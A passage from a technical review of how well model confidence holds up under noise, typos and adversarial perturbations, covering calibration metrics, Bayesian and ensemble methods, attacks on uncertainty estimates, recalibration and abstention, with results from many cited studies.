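Paraphrases leave a prompt easy to read, while typos and scanning errors can remove information. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026) grades the strength of such damage. It applies random character changes, keyboard typos, scanning errors and deleted words at 13 rates, from 0 to half of all characters or words, and compares each output distribution with the one for the clean text. Agreement falls roughly exponentially towards a floor:

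agreement(ε) = (1 − A) + A e^(−kε)

Here ε is the noise rate, k sets how fast agreement decays, and 1 − A is the part of the agreement that noise doesn't affect. Under character noise, each equal increase in ε removes about the same fraction of the agreement that can still be lost. Agreement under word deletion departs slightly from this pattern.

This is the kind of severity curve that image researchers use, but it measures agreement with the original output rather than calibration. Agreement falls both when the model becomes appropriately unsure and when it switches confidently to a wrong answer. At the highest perturbation rates, agreement may not be desirable, since a reader could no longer understand the prompt.

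Other tests count errors or changed decisions. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) reports how typos in 20% of characters affected small models that make quick decisions. On HANS, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, a model with 0.8 billion parameters changed 28% of its decisions and lost 16 points of accuracy. On descriptions of patients who needed triage, it changed at most 3% of its decisions, because several clues pointed to the same decision and some survived the typos. The severity of a given typo rate can therefore depend on the task.

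Accuracy on clean text is also a poor guide to how well a model handles typos. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested 41 models on 500 user requests. Qwen2-7B-Instruct had the highest clean accuracy, 71.8%, but it lost nearly nine times as many points to typos as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which lost 1.3. The test used a single random set of typos, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

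Retokenisation changes a model's input by splitting the same text into different tokens. A model normally receives "probable" as one token, but it can also receive "prob" followed by "able". The correct answer stays the same, which isn't always true after a typo or a paraphrase. In *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, Jain, Day and Can (2026) used retokenisation mainly on OLMo-2 7B, an open model, and could adjust how much of the prompt they split differently.

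Jain and colleagues had the model choose the most probable token at every step, so repeated runs on the same tokens would give identical answers and an entropy of 0. Splitting the same prompt into tokens in different ways still led to different answers on mathematics and programming problems, and some of these answers were correct on problems that ordinary sampling did not solve. These answers isolate the variation that sampling at a fixed input misses. However, the study measured accuracy and internal representations, so it remains open whether disagreement among the answers would predict errors.

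### Sampling the weights of a language model

Training several large language models for an ensemble is expensive, so researchers usually sample only a small set of added weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a pretrained weight matrix W and learns a correction from two thin matrices:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

Here r is the rank, which sets how thin A and B are, and α is a fixed scale. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and r is 9, the correction has about 74,000 weights, compared with 16.8 million in W.

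*Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) makes the matrices A and B random. For each, it draws a much smaller matrix from a learned distribution and expands it to full size. Every draw gives a slightly different model, and the method averages the predictions of four models.

They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, then tested it on two similar science sets (ARC) and four MMLU subjects: computer science, engineering, law and health. The table gives the ECE in percent, averaged over the datasets in each group. The checkpoint ensemble combines versions of the model saved during one training run, and BLoB is an earlier method that learns a Gaussian over the LoRA weights.

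| Method | OpenBookQA | Small shift (ARC) | Large shift (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 9.8 | 19.0 | 35.5 |
| Temperature scaling | 7.2 | 7.9 | 18.2 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 8.8 | 18.5 | 35.0 |
| Checkpoint ensemble | 4.7 | 14.9 | 30.7 |
| Variational inference | 11.4 | 16.7 | 24.1 |
| BLoB | 3.8 | 7.5 | 19.2 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 5.4 | 18.1 | 34.3 |
| Laplace, all LoRA weights | 3.5 | 4.3 | 17.2 |
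| Bayesian-LoRA | 5.7 | 6.7 | 15.2 |

The Laplace approximation over all the LoRA weights had the lowest ECE on OpenBookQA and on both ARC sets. Under the large shift, it was best only in engineering, while Bayesian-LoRA was best in the other three subjects. Last-layer Laplace was well calibrated on OpenBookQA, but on MMLU it was almost as badly calibrated as the single model. The last-layer methods behaved similarly on corrupted photographs.

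The single model's accuracy fell from 77.7% on OpenBookQA to an average of 42.2% on the MMLU subjects. If its ECE on MMLU came entirely from overconfidence, its mean confidence was still about 78%. Bayesian-LoRA was about as accurate on MMLU, at 43.1%, so its advantage came almost entirely from lower confidence. Temperature scaling gave much of the same improvement with one fitted number and no sampling.

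These shifts change the subject of the questions, so the correct answers change too. A method that works on law questions after training on science questions may not work on science questions full of typos. Still, as with photographs, the method that worked best on familiar or slightly unfamiliar inputs was not the best under a large shift.

### Penalising sensitivity that the entropy doesn't reflect

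Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Sensitivity-Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models*, propose to train models against the mismatch directly. Their score for an input x is

SUA(x) = S(x) − λH(x)

where S is the average difference between the model's predictions for x and for perturbed versions of x, H is the entropy of its prediction for x, and λ sets their relative weight. A positive score means that the prediction changes more under perturbation than its entropy would suggest. Training adds a penalty for positive scores, and at prediction time the model can decline to answer if the score is too high.

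In one example, a model has a sensitivity of 0.34 and an entropy of 0.02. With λ = 1, the score is the sensitivity minus the entropy, or 0.32. After training, the sensitivity is 0.11 and the entropy is 0.14, so the score is −0.03 and there is no penalty. The idea is reasonable because it targets the variation between inputs that sampling at one prompt misses. But if the model gives the same confident wrong answer to every version of the prompt, both terms are 0 and the error goes undetected.

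The reported results look strong. On question answering, ECE falls from 0.142 to 0.058, compared with 0.071 for temperature scaling. However, the paper does not give the model, dataset or sample size, so nobody can check or repeat the experiments.

The main theorem is meant to show that a low score limits the risk under the worst perturbation, but its proof doesn't establish this. The proof assumes that λH is at least as large as another quantity, ψ, and then replaces −ψ with −λH as if that made the bound larger, when it actually makes the bound smaller or leaves it unchanged. The proof also replaces the largest change under any perturbation with the average change, which is smaller. If one rewording in a hundred reverses the answer, the average change is small even though the largest change is a complete reversal.

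According to a second theorem, a high score implies a large calibration error. But a model that is always right and fully confident on clean prompts, and changes its answer when they contain typos, has a positive score and an ECE of 0 on clean prompts. The theorem is consistent with this example only because it includes an unspecified slack term that can be as large as necessary. Neither the experiments nor the proofs show that the proposal improves calibration under perturbation, so it remains an untested idea.

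### Which models the evidence covers

Most of this evidence comes from small or old models. The paraphrase studies used GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 2 7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the semantic entropy results come from a 1-billion-parameter model, and the reordering test used two small GPT-4-series models. Lin and colleagues also applied Bayesian-LoRA to two larger models. On mathematics problems, it lowered ECE from 12.2% to 5.8% for the 14-billion-parameter model and from 9.0% to 6.3% for the 30-billion-parameter model, but they tested the large shifts only on Llama 2 7B.

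Larger models may resist typos better. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, typos in 20% of characters changed 16.0% of decisions for a model with 0.8 billion parameters, 8.0% for one with 4 billion and 6.0% for one with 9 billion. But size doesn't explain all the variation, since another 4-billion-parameter model changed 10.7% or 14.9% of its decisions, depending on the format of its answers.

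*Brittlebench* (2026) found that typos and spacing changes lowered accuracy by several points even in the largest models it tested, and that Claude Opus 4.5 lost about as much as open-weight models did. Anthropic has released stronger models since then. These losses in accuracy don't show whether confidence fell by the same amount.

Settling the question for sampled answers would require raising the noise in the prompts step by step and comparing the share of answers in the largest group with accuracy at each step. None of these studies did this for small or large models, so it is unknown whether repeated answers from the strongest current models stay calibrated under heavy perturbation.

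## Perturbations chosen to make the uncertainty estimate wrong

Noise, blur and typos don't depend on the network that processes the input. An attacker can instead search for the perturbation that most harms a particular network's answer or uncertainty estimate. Researchers call the result an adversarial input, and a person often can't see the change.

The attacker may want a wrong answer with low uncertainty, so that a check on uncertainty lets the error through. The attacker may also want a right answer with high uncertainty. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (Ledda, Angioni and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a doctor who wastes time rechecking correct tumour outlines. A third option is to leave every answer unchanged but alter the confidence ranking so that wrong answers get more confidence than right ones. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without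 Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) describes a hypothetical lender that approves the applicants its model is most confident about and is tricked into choosing those who will default.

### Random and optimised perturbations of equal size

A linear model shows why an optimised perturbation can be much smaller than a random one with the same effect. Suppose the logit is w·x, the input has d values, and the perturbation has length r. An attacker who points the perturbation along w changes the logit by r‖w‖. A random perturbation typically changes it by only about r‖w‖/√d, because most of it is perpendicular to w. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 values, so a random perturbation typically has to be about 55 times as long to change the logit by the same amount.

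*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) found that a linear classifier with 2,500 inputs was at least 15 times as robust to random noise as to optimised perturbations. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) also defines intermediate cases, where the attacker can perturb the input only within a random subspace of dimension m. In the linear model, the effect is then about r‖w‖√(m/d), where r is the size of the perturbation, w is the weight vector and d is the input dimension. An attacker limited to a tenth of the dimensions can therefore achieve almost a third of the full effect.

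Random testing can miss a weakness. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) proves that in one setting the chance of hitting a harmful perturbation at random shrinks exponentially with the dimension. In another setting the chance stays above a fixed value, so how much random testing misses depends on the problem.

Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, compared random noise with optimised perturbations on sampled networks. They left half the images in each test set unperturbed. The noise had a standard deviation equal to the largest change the attacker could make to any pixel, so apart from clipping it was at least as large overall as the optimised perturbation. They rejected the most uncertain predictions at every rate from 0% to 99% and averaged the accuracy of the rest. If every attacked image is misclassified, rejecting images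 at random gives an average accuracy of 50%, and a lower average means that clean images tend to be rejected first.

| Dataset and method | All clean | Random noise | Attack on the answer | Attack on the answer and the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, HMC | 100.0% | 100.0% | 63.2% | 60.2% |
| MNIST, dropout | 100.0% | 100.0% | 24.6% | 27.3% |
| MNIST, variational inference | 100.0% | 100.0% | 35.3% | 20.3% |
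| CIFAR-10, dropout | 99.4% | 99.4% | 22.9% | 19.7% |
| CIFAR-10, variational inference | 99.4% | 99.4% | 19.8% | 19.9% |

Random noise of this size made almost no difference. The attacks made uncertainty misleading in every case except HMC on MNIST, which stayed above 50%. Feng and colleagues describe all the methods as close to the theoretical minimum of 12.5%, which overstates the attacks' effect on HMC.

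Distance alone is therefore a poor measure of how severe a perturbation is. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the attacker could change each CIFAR-10 value by at most 0.03, which moves the image a Euclidean distance of at most 1.7. Brightening the whole photograph by 0.1 moves it about 5.5, yet a person would barely notice and the effect on a network may well be small. A severity scale also has to measure the effect on the network's answers and confidence.

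### The hope that sampling would expose attacks

Researchers initially expected sampled networks to disagree on adversarial inputs, because such inputs should lie away from the training data. Ledda and colleagues describe a 2017 detector that used the variance across dropout passes to catch 96% of adversarial CIFAR-10 images, with false alarms on 1% of ordinary ones. A later attack was also designed to lower this variance. It evaded the detector 98% of the time, but needed a large perturbation.

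Ledda and colleagues' experiments suggest why the detector worked at first. As an attack pushes an image towards a wrong class, uncertainty rises near the decision boundary and falls again beyond it. With two classes, a logit that moves from 3 to 0 to −3 gives confidences of 0.95, 0.5 and 0.95. A detector can catch an attack that stops just past the boundary, but a stronger one produces a confident mistake. This fits the table above, where attacks on the answer alone usually defeated the uncertainty check.

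Other papers reported that Bayesian networks resisted attacks outright. One reported 97.0% accuracy for HMC on MNIST under a strong attack. Feng and colleagues found that the attack code applied the softmax function twice and that numerical problems often reduced the gradient to zero, so it gave no direction for changing the input. With these errors fixed, accuracy fell to 2.2% for HMC, and from the reported 93.8% to 0.07% for variational inference.

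They also re-examined a 2018 result that epistemic uncertainty from dropout could reveal attacks on pictures of cats and dogs. After they corrected several errors, detection was no better than chance. They don't dispute the infinite-data theory behind some of the claims, but they found no sign in real networks of the robustness it predicts. In their own tests on MNIST, attacks cut HMC's accuracy from 99.3% to 0.6%, slightly below the single network's 1.1%.

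### Why averaging gives limited protection

An attacker can target the averaged prediction directly instead of fooling each sampled network separately. The gradient of that prediction with respect to the input is the average of the networks' gradients, so averaging preserves any component that the networks share.

Suppose the gradients of several networks' logits are equally long, and half of each one's squared length comes from a shared component while the rest is independent. The average gradient of S networks is then √(0.5 + 0.5/S) times as long as a single network's. For five networks that is 0.77, so the attacker needs a perturbation about 1.3 times as long as one network would require. With unlimited samples the factor rises to 1.4. If the gradients had no shared component, it would be 2.2 for five networks and 10 for a hundred. An ensemble is therefore harder to attack when its networks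 are more diverse, and adding more samples of similar networks helps little.

Sampling fresh dropout masks doesn't prevent these attacks either, because the average over masks is stable even though the attacker can't predict the next mask. Entropy and variance also change smoothly with the input, so an attacker can target them in the same way.

An ensemble helps more if the attacker knows only one of its members. Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, perturbed CIFAR-100 images to lower a vision transformer's confidence without changing its answers, which raised its ECE from 0.064 to 0.572. When they averaged the transformer with a convolutional network, the same perturbed images raised the ensemble's ECE only from 0.028 to 0.091. But the attack did not use the second network, so this result doesn't show how well calibrated the ensemble would remain if it were attacked directly.

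### Doubt about right answers

Obadinma and colleagues also attacked a single 50-layer network with 88.1% accuracy on CIFAR-100. Every perturbation had to leave the predicted class unchanged.

| Attack | Mean confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.916 | 0.052 |
| Raise confidence | 0.996 | 0.124 |
| Lower confidence | 0.465 | 0.540 |
| Lower it on right answers, raise it on wrong ones | 0.502 | 0.606 |

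Because the network is so accurate, raising its confidence increases the ECE only a little. The combined attack's theoretical maximum ECE is 1 − q/K, where q is the accuracy and K the number of classes. To reach it, the attack would have to give every wrong answer a confidence of 1 and every right answer a confidence of 1/K. Here the maximum is 0.99, and the attack got about 60% of the way.

Lowering confidence also took fewer queries to the network than raising it. Starting from 90%, a drop of 10 points took 8.5 queries on average, while a rise took 36.5. Part of this difference comes from the softmax function. Moving from 90% to 80% changes the log-odds by 0.8, while moving from 90% to 99% changes them by 2.4.

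Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, found the same asymmetry in a sampled network. They trained a small Bayesian network on MNIST digits with variational inference and tested it on digits and on letters, which it had not seen in training. Raising the entropy of its predictions on digits was easier than lowering it on letters, but strong perturbations of either kind nearly removed the difference in entropy between digits and letters. When Arce and colleagues kept only the predictions with the lowest entropy, accuracy dropped sharply at every threshold.

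Their experiments with linear regression show a case where the attacker has less freedom. The predictive variance there is

xᵀΛ⁻¹x + σ²

where Λ⁻¹ is the posterior covariance of the weights and σ² is the noise in the data. The attacker can't change σ², and with plenty of data the first term is small. Even with only ten training points, raising the uncertainty of an ordinary input meant moving it well outside the training data. A deep network has no such simple link between distance and uncertainty.

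### Scrambling the ranking

Galil and El-Yaniv attacked ImageNet classifiers by lowering their confidence in right answers and raising it in wrong ones, without changing the answers. To measure the effect, they ranked the predictions by confidence, calculated the error rate among the most confident 1%, 2% and so on up to 100%, and averaged these rates. A random ranking would give the classifier's ordinary error rate, which is in the last column. The other columns show the results for different limits on how much each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, could change.

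| Method | No attack | 0.0005 | 0.005 | 0.05 | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single ResNet-50 | 0.070 | 0.142 | 0.437 | 0.457 | 0.240 |
| Ensemble of five ResNet-50s | 0.064 | 0.083 | 0.279 | 0.381 | 0.224 |
| Single VGG16 | 0.081 | 0.094 | 0.208 | 0.298 | 0.265 |
| VGG16 with dropout, 30 passes | 0.086 | 0.095 | 0.189 | 0.261 | 0.268 |

In these tests, the attacker could see the target network's predictions but not its weights, and designed the perturbations using other networks. For the two ResNet-50 rows, those networks had the same architecture as the target, which made the attack stronger.

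At a limit of 0.005, little more than one brightness step in an ordinary 8-bit image, both ResNet-50 rankings were already worse than random. The smallest limit, 0.0005, is about an eighth of a step, so saving the image in 8-bit format would normally erase the perturbation. An attack that small is mainly a threat where someone can alter the input values just before they enter the network.

Sampling gave some protection. Larger ensembles resisted the perturbations better than smaller ones, and dropout did somewhat better than a single pass. Increasing the dropout passes from 10 to 30 made almost no difference.

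The paper gives two versions of its most striking result, for a network called EfficientNet whose weights the attacker knew. According to the introduction, about 20% of the most confident predictions were wrong, but according to the graph's caption, almost all of the most confident 20% were wrong. The caption is more plausible because EfficientNet is wrong on 22% of all images, so ranking its predictions at random would also give about 20% errors among the most confident ones, and the attack did far more damage than that.

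The attacker has to know, or guess well, which answers are right. This makes a large-scale attack harder, although another accurate model could supply the guesses.

Ledda and colleagues viewed ensembles less favourably, concluding that they were the least robust method and dropout the most robust. They perturbed CIFAR-10 images to lower the uncertainty estimate, whether or not the prediction was correct. With changes of up to 0.03 per pixel value, the variance among five networks fell to about one millionth, while the variance among dropout passes stayed near one ten-thousandth. They also mixed CIFAR-10 images with attacked images from CIFAR-100, which contains classes the networks had not been trained on. Under the strongest attacks, uncertainty checks began to reject the CIFAR-10 images first.

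The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Galil and El-Yaniv compared ensembles and dropout with single networks, but never with each other on the same architecture. Ledda and colleagues also measured the spread itself. Dropout's constant randomness may preserve some of that spread under attack, even when the spread no longer indicates which answers are wrong.

### Statistical guarantees

A test with known attacks can't rule out a better one. Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks*, instead estimate how likely a sampled network is to have any weakness near a given input x*. For a region T around x*, they define

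P( some x in T has |p(x, w) − p(x*, w)| > δ )

where w is a random draw of the weights, p(x, w) is that network's list of class probabilities, and δ is the largest acceptable change.

They draw one network at a time, use a verification program to check the whole region, and count how many networks fail. To estimate the probability within θ, with at most a chance γ of a larger error, it is enough to check

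n > ln(2/γ) / (2θ²)

networks. They set both θ and γ to 0.075, which requires 292 networks, or fewer if the probability is near 0 or 1.

The result depended heavily on the method used to approximate the posterior. On two classes of MNIST digits, the estimated robustness changed gradually with the size of the region for HMC, and less gradually for variational inference. For dropout it jumped almost directly from 1 to 0, as if all the samples were the same network. On road signs, HMC was the most robust method in every test, though sometimes less accurate. Verification was so slow that on the digits it could cover only perturbations of a small part of each image.

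The guarantee covers the sampled networks but doesn't show that their average is calibrated. It is also cautious, because each network may fail at a different point in the region. If 20% of the networks fail somewhere in the region, any single perturbation can make at most 20% of them fail. The later attacks by Feng and colleagues partly support the ranking of methods, since HMC's uncertainty was the least misleading on MNIST, but its accuracy still collapsed.

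*Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (2025) builds the attack into the posterior and derives bounds on the resulting loss. On abalone data, this posterior lowered the NLL under attack from 1.254 to 1.218 but raised it on clean data from 1.159 to 1.173. The gain is small, and the bounds apply only to linear models.

### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training, which trains a network on perturbations designed to fool it, is the standard way to protect accuracy, but it doesn't reliably protect the uncertainty estimate. Galil and El-Yaniv found that it gave no significant protection against their attack on the ranking.

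*Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) compares six existing versions of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, all with single networks. Its uncertainty score is the share of inputs that the network both accepts and gets wrong, averaged over all acceptance thresholds. Averaged over clean and attacked images, one newer version was more accurate than the basic one (69.9% against 68.1%) but had a slightly worse score (8.00% against 7.85%). Since it made fewer mistakes, the worse score must come from a poorer ranking of inputs by uncertainty.

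Their own method trains one network to output a distribution over class probabilities and keeps that distribution stable under attack. It improved both figures, to 71.8% and 6.52%. With basic data augmentation, its accuracy still fell from 88.2% on clean images to 79.9% on the usual corruptions and 55.4% under attacks that changed each value by at most 0.03.

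## What recalibration, distance-aware models and abstention achieve in deployment

Many systems use confidence to decide whether to act on a prediction or defer it. For example, a system might act when its confidence is at least 0.9 and otherwise defer to a person. Researchers call this selective prediction, and the share of inputs the system acts on is its coverage.

| Inputs | Acts on | Accuracy when it acts | Errors | Defers |
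|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 clean | 800 | 97% | 24 | 200 |
| 1,000 perturbed | 600 | 70% | 180 | 400 |

The system defers twice as many perturbed inputs as clean ones and still makes 7.5 times as many errors. If its confidence were calibrated, at most about 60 of the 600 predictions would be wrong.

Better calibration alone would fix this only by reducing coverage. If a correction lowered the confidence of all 600 predictions to 0.7, the system would act on none of them, which would avoid the 180 errors but also lose the 420 right answers. The system can keep some of those answers and still avoid errors only if its confidence also ranks right answers above wrong ones, and a remedy can improve calibration without improving that ranking.

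A confidence threshold sometimes keeps the error rate low even when the input changes. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (Ortiz, 2026) tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, on 300 multiple-choice questions about videos and had it state its confidence in each answer. With up to 18 frames per video, a threshold on that confidence cut the error rate from 23.6% to 9.4% at 63.7% coverage. With six frames, the same threshold gave an error rate of about 9%, and coverage fell to 53.7%.

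Ortiz considers this a failure because median confidence stayed at 0.9 with far fewer frames. For an operator, however, the threshold worked, since the error rate barely changed and the system deferred more often. Six frames may have been enough to answer many of the questions, so this was probably a mild test. The test also used stated confidence, which may behave differently from sampled confidence.

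### Sixteen encoders for satellite images

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) ran a much harsher test on 16 encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of features. Eight were trained on satellite or aerial images, seven were trained on everyday photographs, and one used random filters as a baseline. Lehmann and colleagues froze each encoder and trained a linear classifier, or head, on its features for four datasets of satellite and aerial scenes.

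They then corrupted the test images in three ways, each at five severities. Synthetic clouds and their shadows covered about 20% of the pixels at severity 1 and the whole image at severity 5. Sensor noise simulated a failing detector, and horizontal blur, 3 to 21 pixels wide, simulated the satellite's motion. The table gives averages over the four datasets.

| Test images | Accuracy, all 16 encoders | ECE, satellite-trained | ECE, photograph-trained |
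|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.84 | 0.034 | 0.038 |
| Cloud, severity 3 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Cloud, severity 5 | 0.15 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Sensor noise, severity 3 | 0.15 | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| Sensor noise, severity 5 | 0.08 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| Motion blur, severity 3 | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Motion blur, severity 5 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 |

Nearly all of this error was overconfidence. At cloud severity 5, the average ECE across all 16 encoders was 0.50 and accuracy was 0.15, so mean confidence was about 0.65.

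Training on satellite images gave no advantage on clean images and made calibration worse under every corruption. The pattern was similar on five segmentation datasets, where the model labels every pixel. There, the satellite-trained encoders' ECE grew 4.8-fold on average under the strongest blur, compared with 3.5-fold for the others.

Calibration on clean images was almost useless for choosing an encoder. The rank correlation between ECE on clean images and ECE at cloud severity 3 was 0.07. Swin-Tiny, an encoder trained on photographs, had the highest ECE on clean images (0.064) but the lowest at cloud severity 3 (0.09).

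### Three remedies fitted on clean images

Lehmann and colleagues first tried temperature scaling, fitting the temperature on 400 clean images. At cloud severity 3, it barely changed the average ECE of the satellite-trained encoders, from 0.400 to 0.403, and raised that of the photograph-trained encoders from 0.241 to 0.251. The heads were already well calibrated on clean images, so the fitted temperatures probably had little effect.

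Swin-Tiny was an exception, and its ECE at cloud severity 3 rose by 0.069. It was probably underconfident on clean images. If so, the fitted temperature raised its confidence and removed the underconfidence that had kept its ECE lower under cloud.

A single temperature can't calibrate a network on both clean and cloudy images if its overconfidence differs between them. Suppose a two-class network has 0.95 confidence on every image and is right on 95% of the clean ones and 70% of the cloudy ones. Lowering its confidence to 0.70 on the cloudy images takes a temperature of about 3.5, because the log-odds must shrink from 2.94 to 0.85. The same temperature would lower its confidence on clean images to 0.70, far below its 95% accuracy on them.

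An ensemble of five heads on the same frozen features lowered ECE for 11 of 15 encoders at cloud severity 3, but for only 9 at severity 5. The change in ECE at severity 5 ranged from a fall of 0.182 to a rise of 0.027. Some of the benefit may come from the training procedure, since the ensemble's heads were trained with a different optimiser from the single head.

Replacing the linear head with a Gaussian process roughly halved ECE under severe cloud, at similar accuracy, but tripled it on clean images, from about 0.036 to 0.108. The Gaussian process was also harder to fit, and the first version was unstable for several encoders. Lehmann and colleagues settled on a linear kernel, which makes the Gaussian process equivalent to a Bayesian last layer, so it depends entirely on the frozen features, as the ensemble of heads does. ECE under severe cloud is still large after being halved, so this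 head would suit a system that expects a lot of cloud and can tolerate poor calibration on clear days.

### Abstention under cloud

To test abstention, Lehmann and colleagues rejected the 10% of predictions with the lowest confidence and measured how much more accurate the remaining 90% were than the full set. The gain shrank towards zero as the perturbations became more severe. For a few encoders under sensor noise it became slightly negative, meaning that the rejected predictions were right more often than those kept.

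Part of this decline follows from the drop in accuracy. Rejecting 10% of the predictions, all of them wrong, would raise an accuracy of 0.84 to 0.93, but would raise an accuracy of 0.15 only to 0.17. Even perfect confidence estimates would therefore have produced only a small gain at cloud severity 5.

Other results suggest that the ranking did deteriorate. A measure of how far the confidence ranking falls short of a perfect one (0 is best) rose from 0.038 on clean images to 0.187 at cloud severity 3. Lehmann and colleagues also counted corrupted images that the classifier got wrong with confidence above 0.9 and whose features had moved more than the median. These were about 14% of the images for satellite-trained encoders and 6% for photograph-trained ones. A system with a threshold of 0.9 would have acted on all of them, making at least 140 and 60 errors per 1,000 images respectively.

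### Features that moved too little

Corruption changed the features of satellite-trained encoders less than those of photograph-trained ones. Lehmann and colleagues measured this with centred kernel alignment, which compares how a set of images is arranged in feature space before and after corruption. A value of 1 means the arrangement is the same. The average was about 0.82 for the satellite-trained encoders and 0.61 for the photograph-trained ones.

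A head whose input barely changes gives nearly the same confidence as before, as in feature collapse. Despite the stability, accuracy fell about as much as it did for the other encoders.

Encoders with more stable features tended to have a larger rise in ECE in all 15 combinations of corruption and severity, and the relation was statistically significant in six. But Panopticon, a satellite-trained encoder, had stable features (0.79) and the fewest confident errors of all, so stability alone doesn't cause overconfidence. The photograph-trained and satellite-trained encoders also differ in architecture and size, and training on photographs often includes blurred and recoloured copies. Isolating the effect of the training images would require an experiment that varies only those images.

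### Recalibrating on deliberately damaged images

A temperature fitted on clean images contains no information about damaged ones. Tomani, Gruber and colleagues (2020), in *Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios*, therefore damaged the validation images first:

1. Choose ten strengths of Gaussian noise, so that the network's accuracy falls in equal steps to chance.
2. Add noise of a randomly chosen strength to each validation image.
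3. Fit temperature scaling, or another correction, on the noisy images in the usual way.

The result was tested on other kinds of perturbations, such as rotation, shear and zoom for CIFAR-10 and the 19 standard corruptions for ImageNet. The table lists the mean ECE across all kinds and strengths of perturbation for 6 of the 11 networks.

| Network | Uncorrected | Temperature from clean images | Temperature from noisy images |
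|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG19 | 0.323 | 0.158 | 0.053 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 0.202 | 0.176 | 0.083 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-121 | 0.206 | 0.151 | 0.135 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.130 | 0.049 | 0.050 |
| ImageNet, EfficientNet-B7 | 0.092 | 0.135 | 0.074 |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 0.057 | 0.045 | 0.093 |

Fitting on noisy images gave a lower ECE than fitting on clean ones for 9 of the 11 networks. The CIFAR-10 results are stronger evidence because rotation and shear are unlike Gaussian noise, whereas the ImageNet corruptions include several kinds of noise. For VGG19 on ImageNet, fitting on noisy images doubled the ECE, although Tomani and colleagues describe the method as better for every architecture.

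Ordinary temperature scaling, fitted on clean images, also helped most of these networks, unlike in the satellite study. A plausible reason is that the networks were already overconfident on clean images, and the scaling removed that part of the error.

As in the two-class example, a single temperature fitted on a mixture of clean and very noisy images is a compromise, and it will tend to make predictions on the clean images underconfident. Tomani and colleagues report competitive calibration on clean images only for selected correction methods.

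### One temperature for each severity

ReCalX avoids the compromise by using a different temperature for each level of damage. In *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025) developed it for software that explains a network's predictions by hiding parts of the input, such as blacking out regions of a photograph, and recording how the prediction changes. The network's probabilities therefore have to be reliable on partly hidden inputs.

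ReCalX groups inputs into bins by how much of each input is hidden, such as 0–10% or 10–20%, and fits one temperature for each bin. For each bin, Decker and colleagues used ten damaged copies of each of 200 validation images. At prediction time, the software uses the temperature for the bin that matches the share it has hidden.

The ReCalX evaluation used a calibration score based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which isn't on the same scale as ECE. For a vision transformer on ImageNet with blacked-out regions, the worst error over all perturbation levels was 0.262 without correction, 0.306 with ordinary temperature scaling and 0.008 with ReCalX. For a ResNet-50, it was 0.418 without correction, 0.181 with temperature scaling and 0.013 with ReCalX. The gains were usually large on tabular data too, although on one credit dataset the worst error fell by only 7%.

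These results show how much temperature scaling can improve calibration when the kind and amount of damage are known. The explanation software has this information because it applies the damage itself. A satellite classifier would have to estimate the cloud cover from the image, and a wrong estimate would select the wrong temperature. Decker and colleagues also fitted and tested each set of temperatures on the same kind of damage.

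Neither method changes the network's answers. In the invented example, a perfect set of temperatures would mainly make the system defer more perturbed inputs.

### Distance-aware models

A distance-aware model tries to preserve the evidence that an input is unusual, and it needs only one run per input. Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, describe the main idea as a constraint on the features f(x) of any two inputs:

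c₁‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ ‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖ ≤ c₂‖x₁ − x₂‖

The lower bound prevents feature collapse by keeping the features of distant inputs far apart. The upper bound prevents a small change in the input from causing a large change in the features. Designers approximate the constraint by penalizing the network's derivatives or rescaling each layer's weights.

The model then calculates uncertainty from the position of the features. DUQ uses the distance to the nearest class centre, and SNGP and DUE put a Gaussian process on top of the features. DDU fits a probability density to the training features and treats low density as a sign of uncertainty.

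The weak point of distance-aware models is how they measure distance. A small patch of dirt on the lens can hide a pedestrian while changing only a small part of the image, and a harmless change in brightness can move the whole image a long way in pixel space. A network that preserves pixel distances may therefore be too sensitive to harmless changes.

Postels and colleagues compared distance-aware models with dropout and ensembles on rotated images and on images with increasing noise. Some of the models don't produce probabilities, so they couldn't use expected calibration error (ECE). Instead, they scored how reliably each method gave wrong answers higher uncertainty than right ones, where 100 is perfect and 0 is random. On noisy CIFAR-10 images, the distance-aware model DUE scored 59.6, the ensemble 60.6 and dropout 65.5. On rotated pictures of clothing, DUE scored 24.5, the ensemble 24.3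 and dropout 48.4.

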